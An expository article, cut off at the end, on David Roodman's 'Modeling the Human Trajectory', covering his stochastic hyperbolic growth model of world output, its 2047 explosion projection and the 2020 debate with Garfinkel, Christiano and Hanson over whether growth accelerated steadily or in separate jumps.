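# David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" and the argument that AI could make economic growth explode

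## The idea that growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) is a report by David Roodman on the growth of the world economy over the last 12,000 years. Roodman was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He fitted a mathematical model to estimates of gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. In the fitted model, GWP becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047. Roodman did not believe this would happen, and much of the report considers what to make of a model that fits the past well but predicts an impossible future.

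Open Philanthropy funded causes as different as criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety, and how best to divide money among them depends partly on how soon AI might transform the world. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson explained the connection with economic growth in a later report, Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* Open Philanthropy defined "transformative AI" as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and another colleague had put the chance of it at about 50% by 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Such AI should affect growth measurably, so if there were strong grounds for expecting GWP to grow at about 3% a year until 2100, those probabilities would be much too high.

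Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind "Modeling the Human Trajectory", presents a reasonable case for expecting the world economy to grow by 2.5% a year or less. Even in the high variant of the United Nations' projections, population growth slows to 0.7% a year by 2100. Output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and the faster growth of poorer countries seems to be catching up, which cannot last. Roodman wanted to test this forecast against a much longer record, in which growth has not been steady.

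### Why a rising growth rate leads to infinity

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, whatever its size. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia, so no single exponential curve fits both.

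One short equation covers both kinds of growth:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy (or of the population), s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. If B is 0, the growth rate stays the same at any size, and growth is exponential. If B is 0.5, the economy has to quadruple for its growth rate to double. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This last case is hyperbolic growth in the strict sense, though some authors use the term for any B above 0.

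The strange consequence is easiest to see in the quantity 1/y^B, which shrinks as the economy grows. Under the growth equation it falls by the same amount, s × B, every year. A positive number that falls by the same amount every year must reach zero on a date that anyone can calculate, and when 1/y^B reaches zero, y is infinite. Written out, with y₀ for the size today and t for the years from now, the solution is

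y(t) = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

and the bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(s × B × y₀^B). Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity; "explosion" is the shorter word. Since s × y₀^B is simply the growth rate today, the formula for the date reduces to something very convenient:

time left before explosion = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Suppose that B is 1 and that the economy takes 100 years to double. It is then twice as large and grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 50 years, the one after that 25, and the next 12.5. The sum 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never passes 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. The short formula gives the same result, since such an economy starts out growing at 0.5% a year and 1/(1 × 0.005) is 200.

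An explosion doesn't require B to be as high as 1. With B at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so a first doubling of 100 years leads to an explosion after roughly 341 years. Roodman argued in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a critique of the historical argument, that B only has to be above 0, not equal to 1. He is right about whether an explosion comes, but its timing still depends a good deal on the size of B. If the economy is growing at 2% a year, the explosion is 50 years away if B is 1, 100 years if it is 0.5, and 500 years if it is 0.1.

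Exponential growth also passes every limit eventually, but it does not pass them all by a fixed date. The economist Robert Solow, whose growth models assume a steady rate of technical progress, thought this difference mattered. Roodman quotes his remark that it is one thing to say that a quantity will eventually exceed any bound, and quite another to say that it will do so "before Christmas".

### A formula for population, with a date

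In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were the first to show how well the equation matches a long historical record. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, and their paper was about population, not output.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this was true of creatures that cannot communicate well, but that people communicate well enough to form coalitions. In the limit, humanity would act as a single player in a game against nature. More people could then mean a more capable coalition, better living conditions and a higher growth rate, which would make B greater than 0.

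To test the idea, they gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the equation by least squares, leaving out the 1958 figure. The fit gave a B of about 1.01, which is almost exactly hyperbolic growth in the strict sense, and the estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. It put the explosion at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. That corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, the date they used in their title.

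Their tone was playful. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards and found a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, far earlier than any astronomer's date for the universe. They argued against pessimists who expected famine, saying that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, so our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". But they seriously wanted a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population constant, which they reckoned meant cutting the average family to a little over two children.

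The paper caused a long argument. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists two batches of letters that *Science* printed in 1961, a reply from the three authors in 1962, a 1975 note by James Serrin on whether doomsday was on target, and a 1987 note of his own titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was indeed ahead of the 1960 formula, which gives about 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the real number was about 5.3 billion.

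The growth rate had started falling well before then. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, as Roodman notes, and has since halved. The formula instead implied that by 2019 growth would exceed 12% a year and the population would be over 20 billion, about three times the actual number. United Nations figures from that year, which Roodman cites, put actual growth at about 1%. They also show average births per woman falling from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, close to what the peoplo-stat was supposed to achieve. On Friday 13 November 2026, the world had a little over eight billion people.

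So the extrapolation failed, though population itself did not drop below the curve until the 1990s. The curve may still be a good description of the two thousand years before 1960. Explaining why it held for so long would also help explain why it stopped.

### More people, more ideas

Most later writers rely on an explanation from the economist Michael Kremer, whose *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combined two old ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that in a poor society any gain in output soon turns into more people, and population stops growing only when income per person is back to just enough to keep the population steady. The second is that each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, so a larger population produces more inventions. Unlike land or tools, inventions are what economists call nonrival, meaning that one farmer's use of a better method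 takes nothing away from another's. An idea therefore takes the same effort to discover whether a thousand people or a billion go on to use it.

These assumptions create a feedback loop: more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. In the simplest version, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and the growth rate of population is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of technology. For example, if land is fixed and labour contributes two-thirds of output, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size, which means B is 1.

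That exact value depends on the generous assumption that one inventor raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. Kremer also worked out what happens if each invention adds only a fixed absolute amount, so that percentage gains get harder as technology improves. B then drops to about two-thirds, which delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. The argument applies to the world as a whole, not to single countries, because ideas cross borders. In Kremer's example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can draw on the inventions of at least as many.

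For evidence he put together a population series reaching back a million years. The figures before 10,000 BCE come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those from then until 1900 mostly from the historical atlas of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and the later ones mainly from the United Nations. A few of the entries show the pattern:

| Year | Population (millions) | Average yearly growth until the next entry in the full series |
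|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

The growth rate did not rise steadily. Population did not grow in the century of the Mongol invasions, and it shrank in the century of the Black Death. But over the whole span the growth rate increased several thousandfold, and Kremer firmly rejected the hypothesis that it was unrelated to population size.

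He then estimated B from the data. Using figures up to 1960, before the worldwide slowdown, and giving more weight to growth rates averaged over longer periods, he got 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Extending the data to 1980 lowered the estimate to 1.03. Without the weights, the same extension raised it from 0.91 to 1.43. Kremer advised taking these numbers "with a grain of salt". They don't establish whether B is 0.9 or 1.4, but all four are many standard errors above 0. This evidence depends on the ancient population figures, which several later critics do not trust.

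The paper also presents evidence that depends less on those figures. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island, and nearly ended contact between them. If larger populations invent more, technology should have advanced further on the larger landmasses. In 1500 their technology did rank in order of land area, from the Old World down to Tasmania, whose people lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculated that the five would fall in that order by chance once in 120 times. However, five cases are not many, and the model fits the ranking better than the size of the differences. When he set it to match the population density of the Old World in 1500, it gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre,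 compared with an estimated 0.36.

Kremer did not predict an explosion. In the fuller version of his model, incomes eventually rise too fast for population growth to offset, richer parents have fewer children, and population growth slows, much as actual population growth did after 1968.

### From economic history to AI

By the time Roodman wrote, people concerned with AI had taken up the argument. Garfinkel said in 2020 that Kremer's claim had recently drawn a lot of attention from longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written a short post on the subject called "Hyperbolic growth". The AI forecasting group AI Impacts used numbers to make the case in *Historical economic growth trends*, an undated page that cites an encyclopedia entry from March 2019.

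AI Impacts used estimates of world output by the economist Bradford DeLong, in which growth rates range over five orders of magnitude. The figures correspond to a B of roughly 0.5 to 0.75. With the lower value, the short formula gives an economy growing at 1% a year about 200 years until the explosion. AI Impacts also calculated when the explosion would have been expected at different moments in the past. The projected date was around 2100 based on the economy of 500 to 1000 CE, and the later twentieth century based on that of 1300 to 1950. Growth had instead fallen well behind the trend, and had slowed over the last fifty years.

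AI Impacts was unsure whether the size of the economy or the number of people had driven the earlier acceleration. If it was the number of people, a lasting slowdown seemed likely, because birth rates fall as countries grow rich and no human population can double every few years. But AI Impacts added that this limit is biological and might not hold if machine intelligence can substitute for human labour, which is why the subject interests people who work on AI.

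## Roodman's model, its fit to history and its 2047 projection

If history is modeled as a smooth curve, the fall of Rome and the Black Death are deviations from the curve that have no effect on what came later. Roodman wanted a model in which such shocks alter the rest of history. He also hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output only a possibility in the model, instead of a certainty.

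### Twelve thousand years of output

GWP is population multiplied by output per person, and Roodman compiled the two separately. His population figures up to 1400 come from McEvedy and Jones, whose atlas Kremer had also used, and those from 1500 to 2010 come from the economist Angus Maddison. Maddison is also the main source for output per person, with world averages for 1 CE, 1000 CE and various dates from 1500 onwards. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes output of $400 per person a year, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. With four million people, GWP was then $1.6 billion. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion. All amounts are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

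| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person | GWP (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | $400 | $1.6 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | $444 | $22.2 |
| 1 CE | 168 | $467 | $78.4 |
| 1000 | 265 | $453 | $120 |
| 1500 | 438 | $625 | $274 |
| 1700 | 603 | $658 | $397 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | $712 | $741 |
| 1913 | 1,793 | $1,543 | $2,767 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | $2,104 | $5,318 |
| 2000 | 6,077 | $6,057 | $36,806 |
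| 2019 | 7,620 | $9,663 | $73,640 |

From 10,000 BCE to 1700, population grew about 150-fold, while output per person rose by only about 65%, so growth in the GWP series over that period mostly reflects population growth. To fill the gaps between Maddison's early dates, Roodman assumed that output per person rose and fell with population. That assumption is reasonable over millennia but fails for the Black Death. The series shows output per person falling from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although average incomes in Europe probably rose during that century.

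Roodman gave less weight to the older figures, using error margins from HYDE, a historical database built for climate modelling. The margins are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±25% for 1700 and ±1% for 2000. As a result, the oldest observations count about a third as much as the newest.

### Adding chance to the growth equation

Kremer had predicted the growth rate over each interval from the population at its start and treated the rest as a single error. This leaves out how a shock early in an interval affects growth later in it. A plague, for example, reduces the population, and in a model where growth depends on population size, that slows growth for the rest of the interval. The method is also inconsistent, because two five-year steps give a different model from one ten-year step.

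Roodman's equation has a shock at every instant:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here Y is GWP, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. Multiplying the earlier growth equation by Y gives the term s × Y^(1+B), which represents the output that people reinvest in whatever makes them productive. The term δ × Y is a gain or loss at a constant percentage rate. In the fitted model δ is slightly negative, so it acts as depreciation.

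Chance enters through dW, a tiny step in a continuous random walk called a Wiener process. The steps are independent of one another, and the variance of the walk after t years is t. The constant σ sets how strongly the steps affect output. A bad shock has lasting effects because it lowers Y, and a lower Y lowers all later growth. Good shocks have lasting effects too. Roodman imagines that in some simulated histories people invented the wheel a thousand years earlier, and one breakthrough led to another.

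Roodman chose the square root because it makes the equation solvable; it has no historical justification. With this noise, the quantity 1/Y^B, which falls to zero at the explosion, follows a random process that William Feller studied in 1951 and financial economists later took up. An exact formula gives the probability of any later value given any earlier one. This suits a series whose first two observations are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart. Roodman could therefore fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the actual series most probable.

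The drawback of this convenience is that B controls both how growth speeds up and how big the shocks are. Roodman warned that the model might misjudge the randomness of history as a result. His fitted values suggest that it does, since they imply that the standard deviation of a single year's shock was about 0.5% of GWP in 10,000 BCE and about 10% in 2019. In his own data, growth has been between about −1% and 7% in every year since 1950.

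Roodman compared his method with Kremer's by generating 10,000 artificial histories with a known B of 0.552, sampling each at the same relative spacing as the real data, and using both methods to estimate B. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's. His method had to be more precise because the artificial histories came from his own equation, but the test shows that it is much more precise if the equation is right.

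### An explosion around 2047

Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles each time GWP increases by a factor of about 3.5. A statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth.

Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE look much like the real one, though their timing varies widely. Of twenty that Roodman plotted, one exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median explosion date is 1527. Actual gross world product stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such simulations. Roodman called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen.

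When the model starts instead from GWP in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047 and the chance that no explosion ever comes is about 10^−69, so including randomness does not weaken the model's prediction of an explosion. Without the randomness, the curve passes $500 trillion, ten times the GWP of 2007, in 2037 and $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

The 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047 covers only the imprecision in estimating the median date, assuming the equation is correct. The probability of 10^−69 depends on the same assumption. In the equation, a run of bad shocks can delay growth, but nothing can end the tendency of growth to rise with the size of the economy. If that tendency has weakened since 1960, the probability doesn't apply.

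Roodman also fitted the equation to other versions of the data:

| Data | B | Median explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred, with older figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
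| Preferred, with older figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's output series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Preferred dates, population instead of GWP | 0.56 | 2175 |

Changing the ancient figures has little effect on the projected date. When Roodman scaled each observation up or down by its error margin, which nearly tripled GWP in 10,000 BCE or cut it by almost two-thirds, the date moved by only three or four years. However, this check shifts all the old figures in the same direction, so it does not cover errors that differ from one millennium to the next.

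The treatment of recent data matters more. Using every year after 1950, instead of every tenth year, delays the projected explosion from 2047 to 2073. Roodman used fewer observations because GWP swings around its trend from year to year. The model does not keep track of that trend, so a return to normal after a good year counts as evidence against acceleration and lowers the estimate of B. The argument is sensible, but he described his preference as mild, and it brings the date forward by 26 years.

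The projected date also depends on where the data end. Data up to 2000 give 2031, and adding data through 2019 moves the date sixteen years later, to 2047. The date projected from DeLong's series has already passed.

Fitting the model to population gives almost the same B as fitting it to GWP, but a much later explosion date of 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman thought the date was later probably because birth rates have fallen worldwide. The equation works badly for output per person, which stayed nearly flat for millennia and then shot up. Fitting it to that series gives a B of 1.70, and more than half of the resulting simulated histories explode before 6600 BCE.

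Another problem is that, in the fit with annual data after 1950, an economy starting from the GWP of 1 million BCE has a 0.978 chance of never taking off. Roodman plotted 99 such histories, and 98 of them dwindled away. One possible explanation is that humanity was very lucky, and that only a lucky species would survive to study the question. The other, which he accepted must be at least partly right, is that the model leaves out too much, in particular the Malthusian balance between population and income, which kept early societies from growing or shrinking quickly. With ten-yearly data, the chance of never taking off is 0.61, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the fits don't establish how likely take-off was. Roodman also had doubts about such early data because language, which let ideas spread much faster than before, emerged only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

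### Where the model goes wrong

To test whether the industrial revolution broke with the past, Roodman refitted the model using only data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of these paths. He did the same for other dates from 1600 to 2019, each time using only earlier data. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, although by then the data included the fast growth of the preceding decades. All four observations from 1990 onwards were at low percentiles.

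If the model were correct, these percentiles would spread evenly between 0 and 100, and knowing one would not help predict the next. In the preferred fit to the whole series, Roodman found that they pass a test for evenness (p = 0.49), which is not very demanding with so few observations, but fail a test for independence (p = 0.007). The fit looks good over twelve thousand years partly because the curve runs between the nineteenth century, when growth was faster than the model predicts, and a recent period when it has been slower.

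The recent shortfall in growth matters most for a forecast. GWP rose almost fourteenfold between 1950 and 2019, which under the fitted model should have more than quadrupled the growth rate. In Roodman's data, growth instead averaged 4.7% a year in the 1950s, 5.0% in the 1960s, 3.1% in both the 1980s and 1990s, and 3.6% in the 2010s.

Roodman's model calculates growth from the size of the economy and does not use the current growth rate. Tom Davidson, who studied the model before writing his own report, noticed that its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, even with data up to 2019, when gross world product grew by 2.9%. The model also gave a 50% chance that growth would reach 30% a year by 2043. Davidson pointed out that by starting at 7%, the model skips the first and slowest doublings of the growth rate.

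The short formula from the previous section gives a similar answer. Rearranged, it gives the current growth rate as 1/(B × years left). With B at 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, growth should have been about 6.5% in 2019 and 8.7% in 2026, and should reach 10.7% in 2030. This check is rough because it ignores noise and depreciation. Putting Roodman's fitted values into s × Y^B gives 7.1% for 2019, close to Davidson's figure.

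Actual growth is far below these rates. The International Monetary Fund, whose growth rates Roodman used to extend his series beyond 2010, forecast world economic growth of 3.0% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026). In October it raised the 2026 figure to 3.1%, after growth of 3.5% in 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). On the curve that explodes in 2047, GWP in 2026 would be about 69% higher than in 2019, while seven years of 3% growth would raise it by 23%.

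Starting from the observed growth rate delays the projected explosion by decades. At 3.1% a year, with B still at 0.55, the short formula puts the explosion about 59 years away, in the mid-2080s. Davidson tried something similar with the full model. When he forced growth in 2020 to be 3.5%, the median date for 30% growth moved from 2043 to about 2075. When he forced it to be 2%, closer to growth in the richest countries, the date moved to 2110 or later. He did not claim these versions were better, since they would be too cautious if recent decades have been unusually slow. But they show that the 2047 date depends on growth returning almost immediately to a path it left decades ago.

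Roodman posted the paper to arXiv, an online archive of research papers, in May 2026. It is still dated June 2020, and its data end in 2019, so the 2047 estimate doesn't reflect growth after 2019.

### What an infinite forecast might mean

Roodman meant the exercise as an outside view, a forecast from the base rates of past cases. He did not think it should override the details of the present case, and he accepted that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. But he was reluctant to dismiss the result just because infinity is impossible. He drew on Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had fitted similar equations to population and financial data. They argued that when a model reaches infinity, it has gone beyond the conditions in which it works, and a factor that was once negligible has become important.

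Roodman suggested that his model ignores several things, including delay. It treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread around the world instantly. That may be close enough when the economy grows by 1% a year, but not if it grows by 1% an hour. Allowing for delay keeps output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous. The model also assumes that people invest a fixed share of output, when in reality they would respond to such drastic changes, or even anticipate them.

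Energy and natural resources are a more serious omission, because they could reverse the outcome. Roodman simulated an economy in which resources renew by 0.1% a year while production uses them up. The renewal made growth take off about a thousand years sooner than in the same economy with fixed resources. Then the economy exhausted its resources, and output fell to zero. He hoped that this was unrealistic, and the simulation assumes that nobody changes course as resources run out. But it is a counterexample to the objection that any model with accelerating growth must be wrong because it predicts infinite output. Growth in this model accelerates in much the same way, but output then collapses.

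Roodman therefore took the infinity as a sign of instability. He wrote that if the long-term pattern continues, some sort of economic explosion will happen again, most plausibly through AI, and that it could be very large without being infinite. Output could also plunge, through environmental damage or an AI disaster. He concluded that the forecast that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less underestimates how far growth could move from its present rate, in either direction, but he did not offer a number of his own.

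## Steady acceleration or separate jumps: the 2020 dispute over the historical record

Roodman drew one curve through twelve thousand years of economic growth. Economic historians more often describe two revolutions, one in farming and one in industry, with slow growth in between. If they are right, the curve mostly connects two separate jumps, and there is less reason to extend it into the future. Roodman debated this at length with Ben Garfinkel and Paul Christiano in September 2020, three months after the report came out.

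### First reactions

The earliest readers were less interested in the historical data than in whether the report mattered. On 16 June 2020 Aaron Gertler posted a link to Roodman's report on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Three days later a commenter, Jc_Mourrat, wrote that accelerating growth was no great mystery, since Kremer had explained it in 1993 and had adjusted his model for the later slowdown. The commenter added that models of early growth usually stop working eventually. In the commenter's view, Roodman had made a useful "technical contribution" by fixing a small inconsistency in how researchers estimate the model, but had added nothing new about whether an explosion is coming.

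This is fair as far as the theory goes. But modeling randomness also let Roodman run his percentile tests, which are some of the better evidence against his own curve.

In the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised research for people working on AI safety, Nicholas Joseph wrote that accelerating growth fits the long record very well and plain exponential growth fits the last 70 years quite well, but he couldn't tell which was relevant to the future. Rohin Shah, another writer for the newsletter, took the report to show that explosive growth from AI is plausible, however crazy it sounds. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why AI should continue the old curve. The reader thought it would be a huge coincidence if AI arrived just as population growth ran out, unless both had the same cause.

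### Hanson's growth modes

By 2020, the main alternative to a smooth curve was already twenty years old. In the version of his report on Open Philanthropy's website, Roodman credited Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, as the first to study output, not just population, over such a long period. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) used DeLong's output series but replaced the figures before 10,000 BCE with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence. His series starts two million years ago, with about ten thousand people.

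Hanson modelled this history as the sum of several exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate. A fast-growing curve that starts from almost nothing makes no visible difference for a very long time. Then it overtakes the slower ones, and the growth rate of the total rises to match its own. Hanson suggested thinking of such a curve as a new sector growing inside an old economy.

He tried two versions, a simple sum of four exponentials and a more flexible combination of three:

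| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest from | Doubling time, flexible version | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

By Hanson's measure, the simple sum had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because four exponentials require eight numbers, a starting level and a growth rate for each, while a hyperbolic curve requires three at most. When Hanson fitted the simple sum to data ending in 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold.

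Hanson could not connect the 58-year mode with anything in history. It seemed to be there only to make the industrial revolution gradual enough. He therefore preferred the flexible version, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the simple sum. A higher value makes the transition sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson's estimates were 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He reasoned that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. This version also has eight parameters, and its average error was 1.7%. But with data ending in 1900, it predicted only 22-fold growth over the next century.

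The recent slowdown is a problem for Hanson as well as for Roodman. Doubling every 15 years requires growth of about 4.7% a year, and doubling every 6.3 years requires about 11.6%, but the world economy has lately grown by 3% to 3.5% a year.

### Garfinkel's case against a long acceleration

Garfinkel, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, began *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* by discussing the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for the years between 10,000 and 400 BCE all come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

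A later review, Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (2023), supports him. It compared six sets of population estimates and judged the quality of all of them "surprisingly poor". Compilers usually adjust earlier compilers' numbers, which were themselves adjusted from older ones, so agreement between them is little evidence that they are accurate. Kremer, Maddison and the HYDE database all draw on McEvedy and Jones, who relied on still older work and based their figures for the time before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. They joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". The output figures also depend on these population estimates, because DeLong inferred ancient incomes from Kremer's series. Hanson and Roodman therefore fitted different curves to many of the same guesses.

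Garfinkel also pointed out that, even if the figures were accurate, a positive B for the whole of history would do little to show that growth had accelerated steadily. If a population did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a steady 2% a year, the usual regression would still give a B above 0. To distinguish long acceleration from a single jump, a researcher has to run the regression on data that exclude the jump.

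He therefore fitted the growth equation to population from 10,000 BCE to 1700. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not reject exponential growth. B became significantly positive only when he extended the data to about 1750. When he gave longer intervals more weight, B was above 0 for most end dates, but this result disappeared without one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began.

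The interval rules out Kremer's B of 1, but it reaches 0.5, close to the 0.56 that Roodman found for population. It is therefore nearly as compatible with Roodman's acceleration as with no acceleration.

Garfinkel hoped for better evidence from radiocarbon dating. A larger population should leave behind more charcoal, bones and other organic remains, so archaeologists can estimate how a region's population changed by counting the dated remains from each period and correcting for the loss of older material. Most of the graphs Garfinkel found showed a short, steep rise, which archaeologists often linked to the start of intensive farming, and in many regions a plateau or decline followed. Averaged over the few thousand years around each rise, growth was about as fast as the standard estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. That would mean growth accelerated little between the two revolutions. However, he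 read these rates off published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis, and he thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data were almost useless for this question.

He drew his case for a single transition mostly from historians. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much anyone could produce. Chinese growth between 200 and 1800 seems to have come largely from new crops, newly cleared land and better markets, and less from inventions. The industrial revolution was also very local. It began in Britain, although China had similar technology and around thirty times as many people, which is odd if more people produce more ideas. Institutions can also matter far more than population size. South Korea's economy, for example, may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's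 for much of its history.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano had previously argued for a long acceleration, and said that Garfinkel's conclusion would change his view in an important way if it held up. In the comments on Garfinkel's review, he accepted the main criticism of the data. The apparent rise in growth after 1 CE would vanish if the population estimate for that year were off by a factor of 1.5, and he thought the real error could easily be larger. But he thought this removed one piece of evidence for acceleration without providing evidence for jumps.

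He then checked whether constant growth was compatible with the older figures. Suppose the world economy grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, as it does in Roodman's series. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, the total increase over those years would have been

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000-fold

In Roodman's series, GWP grows about 49-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE. If it had grown 13,000-fold, his figure for 1 CE would imply a GWP of about $6 million in 10,000 BCE, enough to feed some 15,000 people at subsistence. The standard population estimate for that date is four million. Ancient population estimates are unreliable, but they are probably not wrong by a factor of more than 250.

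But Christiano saw that the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If growth was only twofold between 1 CE and 1500, the same calculation gives

2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100-fold

This is roughly twice the increase in Kremer's population figures, which is a believable error for numbers this old. Kremer has 170 million people in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. A small revision of the first figure, to about 210 million, would mean that the population doubled over those fifteen centuries, and would make constant growth from the start of farming to 1500 hard to rule out.

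Much of the gap between 13,000 and 100 comes from the two centuries after 1500, which only the first calculation includes. Christiano thought anyone who believes in two revolutions has to start the second one by 1500. Garfinkel attributed much of the growth in those centuries to potatoes and maize from the Americas. He considered this a fluke, but admitted that one could also see it as a result of technical progress.

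Because the data are so weak, the choice between the models depends heavily on which seemed more likely beforehand. Christiano preferred continuous acceleration because it is simpler. A model with three exponentials has more parameters, so each particular choice of them is less likely in advance. He also thought the three-exponential model was a terrible fit to the figures after 1500, which are the most reliable. He thought the main reason to take it seriously was a traditional belief in distinct revolutions, which rested on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusted. The radiocarbon graphs did not persuade him either, since a smooth model with enough random noise also produces sudden rises at different times in different places.

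Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials, so a bad fit after 1500 counts only against Hanson's version. The figures after 1500 are not that reliable either. He recalled that as late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He accepted that his view was less elegant than Christiano's.

They also disagreed about Britain and China. Christiano estimated that Roodman's model, started in 1000 CE, would predict the date of an industrial revolution only to within 500 to 1,000 years. So, he argued, if China would have industrialised a few centuries after Britain, the difference could be noise. Garfinkel replied that hardly any economic historian thinks China was close. Its population grew rapidly in the eighteenth century, but mainly because farmers planted American crops on poor land, and one set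 of estimates shows income per person falling by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840.

Christiano's best question was why so many things should have changed at once. Garfinkel had listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education and organised research. If they changed independently, growth should have risen gradually. Garfinkel suggested that some changes had triggered others. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, and high wages gave people a reason to invent labour-saving machines, which cheap coal made economical to run. This account explains how growth could jump, but it begins with a trade boom that was already speeding growth up. Christiano replied that he mostly wanted to forecast this earlier acceleration.

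### Roodman's reply, and what jumps would predict

Roodman mostly agreed with Christiano. Besides his point that B only has to be above 0, his comment on the review objected to how nearly everyone in the debate judged whether a model fits. Suppose that someone describes history as

y = f(t) + e

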